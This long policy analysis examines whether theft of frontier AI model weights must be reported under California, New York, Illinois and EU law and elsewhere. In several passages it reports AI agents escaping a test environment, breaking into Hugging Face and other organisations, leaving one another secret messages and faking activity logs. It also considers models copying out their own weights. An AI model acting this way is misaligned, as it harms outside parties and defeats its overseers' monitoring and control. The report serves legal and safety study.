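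Reliable records of how much data left during a break-in can sometimes rule out theft of the whole model. If only one gigabyte left, the intruder cannot have sent out a two-terabyte model, even after hundredfold compression. A larger transfer is harder to judge. At the compression reached with the smallest Qwen model, about 145 gigabytes could hold all two terabytes in damaged but repairable form. A company that saw 7% of the file's size leave could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that most of its model was safe.

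Alarms from answer-checking are even harder to interpret, because a software bug can also set them off. Rinberg and colleagues advise treating them as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise". With a false-alarm risk of 1%, a company that separately monitored 1,000 servers with no theft could get up to about ten false alarms, so the 1% figure does not make an alarm 99% likely to be a theft. One alarm alone would be weak grounds for a reasonable belief that someone had taken weights. An alarm on a server that had also sent unusual traffic to an unknown address would be much stronger evidence, and a developer that ignored it would find it hard to argue later that the reporting deadline had not started to run.

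A full account takes much longer. OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack more than five weeks after its own alert, even though it had the agents' transcripts. A human thief would leave no such record and might delete some of the logs. A developer reporting a suspected theft after three days could probably describe the break-in and give an upper limit on how much data had left, but would be much less likely to know who had the copy or what they meant to do with it.

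## What must be reported in California, New York and Illinois?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term the same way. The theft of model weights counts only once it has led to a death or an injury, so a developer with good logs may know within days that somebody has copied its weights and still have nothing to report. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

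### The harm condition

In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, the definition of a critical safety incident lists unauthorised access to, modification of and exfiltration of "the model weights" of a frontier model, followed by the condition that the event "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same clause.

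People who rely on summaries can miss the condition. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law-firm article, describes a safety incident in New York as an event that shows an increased risk of critical harm, for example through "compromise or release of model weights". New York's legislature replaced that definition in 2026.

Lawyers could argue that the condition limits only exfiltration, because courts sometimes apply a qualifier only to the last item in a list. Unauthorised access would then be reportable even if it hurt nobody. But access, modification and exfiltration share one object, "the model weights", and the condition comes after that object, so it most naturally limits all three. It would also be strange for the condition to limit only exfiltration. An outsider who steals weights must first gain unauthorised access to them, so the condition would matter only when the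 thief was an insider with permission to open the files.

The bill's history also supports this. A late change narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the week the bill passed.

### What counts as resulting in injury?

The clause sets no minimum severity for the injury and no time limit, so a single broken arm would make the theft reportable, even years later. Financial loss of any size doesn't count. If criminals used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the theft would not be reportable under this clause.

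Someone also has to connect the injury to the theft. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a drug case, the US Supreme Court held that a death "results from" a drug only if it would not have happened without the drug. State courts need not follow that decision when they interpret their own laws, but a developer could reasonably cite it. Suppose a poisoner got advice from a stolen model, and a free open-weight model would have given the same advice. The developer could argue that the poisoning would have happened anyway, so the injury did not result from the theft.

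The poisoner's own decision further complicates the causal link. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, treated harm inflicted by another person as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The current laws have no such rule for weights, so a court would have to use general principles of causation.

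The developer's lack of information may matter more than these legal points, since it cannot see how anyone uses a stolen copy. The police might find the copy on a suspect's computer, but they would have to recognise it and tell the developer.

The injury condition also delays the deadlines. California's 15 days run from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a theft does not become one until it has hurt somebody. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer reasonably believes that an injury has happened and that the theft led to it, so an alarm that justifies only a strong suspicion of theft does not start them.

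All three laws have a faster procedure for emergencies, but it does not solve this problem because it covers only critical safety incidents. If such an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours from discovering this to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. If a terrorist group stole a model yesterday and plans to use it tomorrow, the theft has not yet hurt anyone, so it is not a critical safety incident and the 24-hour duty does not apply. A court might resist this result, since the legislature plainly wanted early warning of emergencies. But the definition leaves the court little room to do so, because the 24-hour duty still applies in other cases, such as a theft that has injured one person and threatens more.

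### Could another part of the definition cover a harmless theft?

The definition has three other parts. One covers loss of control of a frontier model, but it too requires death or bodily injury, so it does not cover a theft that has hurt nobody.

Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

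- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so a developer's weights might count as property worth more than $1 billion. But when a human thief copies the files, the model itself does none of these things. The argument is slightly stronger for self-exfiltration, because a model that copied itself to an outside server would be evading its developer's control. Someone would still have to show a loss of more than $1 billion even though the developer still had its own copy, and all three laws do not count a fall in the value of a company's shares.

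Only the remaining part, on deception, requires no injury or loss. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that forged its activity logs while copying its own weights might well meet this test, but one that sent the weights out through an unguarded connection without hiding anything probably would not.

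The deception clause might also cover some tampering by humans. If an attacker retrained a company's monitoring model to conceal certain activity, the altered model could arguably be deceiving its developer. Ordinary theft by an outsider or an employee involves no deception by a model, so it meets none of the definition's four parts until somebody is hurt.

### The duties compared

Once an incident meets the definition, the three laws impose similar duties, though California gives developers five times as long to report.

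| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
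| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description; the state's form also asks about internal use |
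| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First summary report by the state | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Duty to report starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

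The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no fine under these provisions for failing to report. This could matter for a start-up that has spent heavily on training but has little revenue yet. Even for a large developer, a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of training a model.

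These laws require only developers to report. If a cloud provider or licensee loses a copy of the weights, the state may not find out unless the developer does. A developer could require cloud providers and licensees in its contracts to notify it of any loss.

The laws also require little detail in the reports. A developer does not have to name the thief, estimate how much data left or explain how the weights could be misused. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, a developer whose model had been modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe in its report the limits of what it knew. This would cover a model that a thief had stolen and retrained. The reporting section of the 2026 amendment does not include that provision, but it does not stop a developer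 from admitting what it does not know.

State officials may pass reports to other parts of government. In California and Illinois they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, while in New York this is optional. The public gets only anonymised, aggregated information in annual reports, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an entry concerns.

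Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites developers and members of the public to submit these reports confidentially through the California emergency office's portal. A developer could also use the portal to voluntarily report a theft that has injured nobody, but the law might not keep that report confidential. SB 53 exempts reports "of a critical safety incident" from the public records law, and such a theft is not one. Other exemptions might apply, for example for trade secrets, but a cautious company lawyer could see the uncertainty as a reason not to report.

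### When does the Illinois law start?

Accounts of the Illinois law give both 2027 and 2028 as its starting date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. But the same article later includes incident reporting among the duties "beginning January 1, 2028".

In Illinois, developers must report critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. The final section of the enrolled text makes the whole Act effective on that date, and the section on critical safety incidents has no date of its own. Only the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and to hire an independent auditor have the 2028 date. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

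### Describing how "unreleased" weights are secured

All three states separately require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework that describes their cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" this, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. None of the laws sets a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest protections.

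The word "unreleased" may mean weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of every closed model, even one with millions of users. Or it may mean only the weights of models not yet released in any form. A company would then have to describe its security for a model in testing but could stop once the model went on sale.

The text gives some support to each reading. All three laws define "model weight", so "unreleased" more naturally describes the weights than the model. But the laws also require developers to publish the "release date" of each frontier model they deploy, which suggests that a model is released when customers can use it. The first reading is probably right, because the second would leave out the most widely used models, which sit on the most servers. A developer that wanted to disclose less could still make a respectable argument for the second.

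Even on the broader reading, the duty doesn't cover all weights. It excludes open-weight models, which is sensible because anyone can download them for free. It is less clear whether it covers copies given to licensees. Mistral's leaked model came from an early customer, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether giving weights to one company under contract counts as "releasing" them. The duty also mentions only modification and transfer, so developers may not have to say how they stop an intruder from reading weights without copying them.

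A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. A theft that nobody has to report could therefore still lead to a penalty. Suppose a company promised that two people would approve every transfer of weights, and a thief succeeded because the company had switched that control off. The company might have broken the law even if the theft injured nobody.

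The state would first have to find out, and Illinois is the most likely to, because from 2028 it requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Auditors must describe material deviations from the law's requirements on frameworks, and an auditor checking the controls on weights might well come across a theft. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but could remove the details of a theft to protect its cybersecurity.

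### How the harm condition got in

Under earlier bills in California and New York, an incident could be reportable even if it injured no one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, covered "Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

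SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable measures to protect their models, not just describe their security. Those measures would have had to cover "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The first text of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate posted in March 2025, used the same list of events involving weights. It required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm and again set a 72-hour deadline. The version that passed in June and that Hochul signed in December kept the list and the deadline.

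The older wording would have produced quite different results in several ordinary cases:

| Event | SB 1047 and the early RAISE texts | The three current laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies a frontier model and keeps it secret | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| An employee publishes the weights by mistake | Reportable on the same test | Not reportable |
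| A model copies out its own weights and hides this from its developer | Reportable on the same test | Possibly reportable, as deception |
| Somebody uses a stolen model to injure one person | Reportable on the same test | Reportable, if the developer can connect the two |

The older test also left room for argument, since a developer could have claimed that a stolen model added no demonstrable risk because free models were nearly as good. But it would have had to make that judgement soon after the theft, while under the current laws it can wait to see whether anybody gets hurt.

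The change began in California in the summer of 2025. An earlier version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had passed the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection by 10 votes to 0. Amendments then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. They removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The analysis does not list these categories, but the clause on weights is almost certainly one of them, since it is one of only three that now require harm.

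The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener bargained with industry in the final weeks and accepted weaker protection for whistleblowers. The definition of incidents may have changed in the same negotiations, but the article does not show that it did. The committee's list of amendments gives no separate reason for counting a theft of weights as an incident only if it results in an injury.

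New York Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of California's text while keeping several of New York's own provisions. The deal kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the original definition of a safety incident. Hochul signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

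The stricter rule may briefly have been in force in New York. The version signed on 19 December 2025 was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about 19 March 2026. The amendment that moved the start to 2027 came eight days later. Read literally, the two texts required a large developer whose weights were stolen in that period to report the theft even if nobody was hurt, provided there was evidence of increased risk.

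Illinois then closely followed the other two states, so the harm condition appears in all three laws. The available explanations for it are a compromise with opponents in California and a wish for similar laws elsewhere. The agreement between the states is therefore weak evidence that each legislature decided a harmless theft was not worth reporting.

### California's first test

The first public test of SB 53 came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

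Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for three of the four parts of the definition. Neither company had reported any injuries, so the clauses on weights and loss of control did not apply, regardless of what the agents had reached inside OpenAI's network. The damage also seems to have been far too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is more difficult. METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during an evaluation. The clause excepts only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. The office could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control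 as routes to catastrophe, and the agents had done both.

Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, when much of the evidence about the agents' behaviour was not yet public. The statement was one office's view and does not bind a court or Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law and has announced an investigation into the hack.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text supports this fairly well, because it listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls. But the state would also have had to accept that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Bores called Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a mistake and argued that governments should plan for attacks before they happen.

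Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If a developer files no reports, officials cannot easily tell whether it has had no qualifying incidents or has failed to report them.

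OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the incident they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom's office defended the law and said it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53's update process is narrower than that suggests. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to remove the harm condition.

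New York has a quicker option, because the New York State Senate's text lets the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody. Developers would probably object that a regulator cannot restore by rule what the legislature removed from the definition, but the office could reasonably reply that the text lets it consider "additional" requirements.

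## What must be reported in the European Union and in other countries?

Most of the leading American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, promising the European Union that they will report a theft of weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The law behind the code, the EU's AI Act, defines a "serious incident" by the harm it leads to. A company that has not signed could therefore argue, as it could in California, that a theft is not reportable until it hurts someone.

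The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in San Francisco could have to report a theft to the EU but not to California.

### Which models the Act covers

The relevant duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

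In practice, whether a model belongs in this class usually depends on the computing power used to train it. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models that used less. Even this lower threshold is about 18 times the computing power used to train the largest LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023.

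Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* gives the text of the two duties. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

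The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an introductory paragraph explaining the law, applies this protection to models sold on their own or built into products. The next recital lists theft and accidental leaks as dangers to guard against. But the Act doesn't set a number of days for reporting or list security measures.

### What signatories promise about security

The Commission published the missing detail in July 2025, in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A signatory must first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These attackers must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.

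The Code describes the non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. RAND described the attackers that its SL3 should stop in nearly the same terms. Insiders include disgruntled employees, spies who get hired, and the models themselves, and the Code puts accidental leaks under the same heading. The Code does not name states as attackers, but a frontier developer would find it hard to justify not expecting attacks from them.

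The Code then lists six objectives for protecting stored and running weights, each with a measure:

| Objective | Listed measure |
| --- | --- |
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Stop copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with alerts when someone tries it |
| Protect weights in storage and in transit | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with keys on a dedicated security chip |
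| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" |
| Keep intruders away from the machines | Restricted entry to data centres, with regular inspections |

Signatories must also check at least every six months which people and programs are allowed to access the weights. They run background checks on staff who might gain access, and put models in sandboxes to make self-exfiltration harder.

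These measures protect "unreleased" parameters. The meaning of "unreleased" is clearer in the Code than in the American state laws, because the Code's security commitment lasts until the company publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. A closed model that is already on sale should therefore still count as unreleased.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes some sense, since stealing such a model would usually add little danger. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a closed model could lose the Code's protection while millions of people are still using it.

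It is also unclear how a company should compare two models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than a free one at most things but better at biology. The Code requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, so the cautious answer is that such a model is not exempt. The Act itself has no such exemption. The Code's exemption does not cover incident reporting, so the theft of an exempt model could still be reportable.

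Industry critics objected that the protections for weights were too prescriptive. A company with an unusual network might guard its weights well without, for instance, keeping its encryption keys on the specified kind of chip. The text largely meets this objection by letting a signatory replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in the model report it sends to the AI Office. A signatory can also introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable.

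This flexibility makes compliance harder to check. The AI Office has to judge, from a document the company wrote, whether a substitute works as well as the original. The Code requires outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate.

### How quickly signatories must report

The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on what its model's involvement led to:

| Outcome | Deadline |
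| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The same deadlines apply if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the outcome. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report.

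Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration more broadly than most engineers would. Their definition covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. Opening the files without copying them would therefore count as exfiltration if an intruder did it. Stealing an encryption key might also count, if a key is an "associated asset". OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's secrets in July, and OpenAI might then have had to work out whether any of those secrets protected weights.

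The definition does not clearly cover accidental leaks. If an engineer uploads the weights to a public site by mistake, nobody has taken them from "secure storage" without permission, at least until strangers download them. The Code treats accidental leaks as a danger that security measures should prevent, but its reporting rules do not mention them. A company would be unwise to rely on this gap, because such a leak is probably a "serious cybersecurity breach" anyway.

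The wording also fits ordinary theft poorly. The deadlines apply if the "involvement" of a model led to the breach, which better describes a model breaking into a system than a model being stolen. But the definition of exfiltration explicitly includes theft by unauthorised actors, so the drafters must have meant the rule to cover it.

A first report must contain more than the American states require. It covers the dates, any harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company also records which information is missing. It sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company can resolve a theft without recovering the stolen copy if it has repaired whatever harm it can and dealt with the remaining systemic risk.

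### Does a theft count before it does harm?

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" is serious if it causes one of several harms, even indirectly: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The list does not include security breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that have caused one of these harms.

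There is good reason to doubt this argument, because the Code's other three deadlines already cover all the harms on the Act's list. If a breach counted only when it caused one of them, the five-day rule would do little more than change the deadline for some incidents that were already reportable. There would also have been little reason to name the exfiltration of weights, which may take months to hurt anyone. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page from the European Commission, confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code as an adequate way to comply. The AI Office would therefore probably expect a signatory to report a theft within five days, though a court could disagree.

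A theft alone might also meet the Act's definition if copying the weights counts as serious harm to property. But the owner still has the weights, which is also a difficulty under the state laws. The definition is also limited to incidents "of an AI system", meaning a working product, and copying files from a storage server is not obviously such an incident. Self-exfiltration fits the definition better because the system's own behavior causes the incident. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

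Even on the narrow reading, the AI Office might eventually learn that a signatory's model weights were stolen. As Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the Code also covers "near misses", which the Act does not mention. These are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. If a near miss materially undermines a company's case that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its report on the model and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. However, the company only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time, which could be much longer than five days.

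### Companies that did not sign

As of September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. In addition, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for weights. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers is on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign.

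Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* requires them to show compliance "through other means". They need adequate security for their weights, but they have not promised to use the Code's measures or meet its deadlines. If somebody stole Meta's weights and hurt nobody, Meta could argue that Article 3(49) was the only test and that the theft did not meet it. Its position would then be similar to its position under the American state laws, although the EU's list of harms is wider and includes serious damage to property.

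The argument would carry some risk. The AI Office could reply that the Code shows what the Commission considers serious, and it can demand documents from the company. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company that had not signed might face closer scrutiny after a theft. The stakes are lower for a company that publishes its best models, because anyone can already download the weights for free.

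### Models that are still in testing

The EU AI Act may have a larger gap for models that nobody outside the company has used. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". One of the two models in OpenAI's July test was a research model that the company never meant to release. If a thief had copied its weights, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply to the model.

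The Code suggests that reporting duties can apply before release, since its commitments on security and incidents cover a model's entire life, including development, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the Act. The Act itself provides a better argument. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen well before release. A recital also mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development or use.

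The exclusion matters most for internal models and is weaker for a model that the company already sells and is testing again. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have already raised the exclusion over the summer's escapes from test environments. The courts have not yet settled the issue.

### The first reports and the first questions from Brussels

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far above California's $1 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August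 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not delay these rules. One postponed duty, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on the original date (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter if a developer kept a theft quiet.

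OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office under the Act. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. In the other, they used a German-language website as a message board. Outside researchers made the RubyGems incident public. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggested that the company might be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

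The Hugging Face report is the closest thing to a precedent for reporting a theft that causes no harm. Nobody had reported an injury, and California's officials had decided that the same attack was below their threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's decision to report does not settle whether the law required it, because a company may report a doubtful case as a precaution. The Code makes this easier, since signatories agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

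It is unclear whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline. On 20–21 July the company connected its agents to the attack, which would put the deadline at about 25 or 26 July. Hennis, who took the report to be about the German website, wrote in early September that neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said when it was filed.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Constantin reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these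 insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as investigations.

In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed. These questions suggest that the incident reports had not given officials all the information they wanted. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies still decide how, when and what to report. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the EU's most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU also does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

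A Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers let the AI Office order a developer to take a model off the market, but they would do little about a stolen copy because the office cannot order a thief to delete the files.

### Britain, China and South Korea

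As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so Britain had no such requirement. The British government's 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security calls for proportionate protection of confidential model weights, but the code is voluntary and does not require developers to report a theft to the authorities.

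China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set some of the shortest deadlines anywhere. An ordinary network operator must report an incident within four hours if it is classed as "relatively major" or worse. The rules are not specific to AI, and the classification depends on factors such as the importance of the stolen data and the size of the losses. The theft of a leading model could well qualify, but the developer would have to decide within hours, possibly before it knew whether the weights had been stolen.

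South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the AI systems trained with the most computing power to manage risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act does not mention model weights or set a deadline for reporting individual incidents, so developers have no clear duty to report a theft when it happens.

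## What do US federal rules and bills for frontier AI require?

Until January 2025, the federal government required developers to report who held their weights. No federal rule written for frontier AI has since required them to report a theft. Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would require developers to report a theft within days, whether or not it had injured anyone. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and its published terms do not mention weights.

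### The duty that lapsed

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. From January 2024, a company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. Companies also had to share safety test results, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting the information every quarter, but it never finalised the rule.

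The order did not list theft as an event to report. A developer that knew a thief had a copy of the weights might still have had to disclose it, because the thief would then possess them, but perhaps not until its next regular report. The order would have been more useful as a record of who was supposed to have a model, which could have helped officials ask better questions when a copy turned up somewhere else.

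Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the duty lasted less than a year. His administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* objected that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That is a weak objection to the part about weights, since a developer can hardly protect its weights if it doesn't know who holds them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make reportable

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident uses the same wording on weights as the three state laws, covering unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration. It leaves out the harm condition, so a developer would have to report a theft even if the thief had never run the model.

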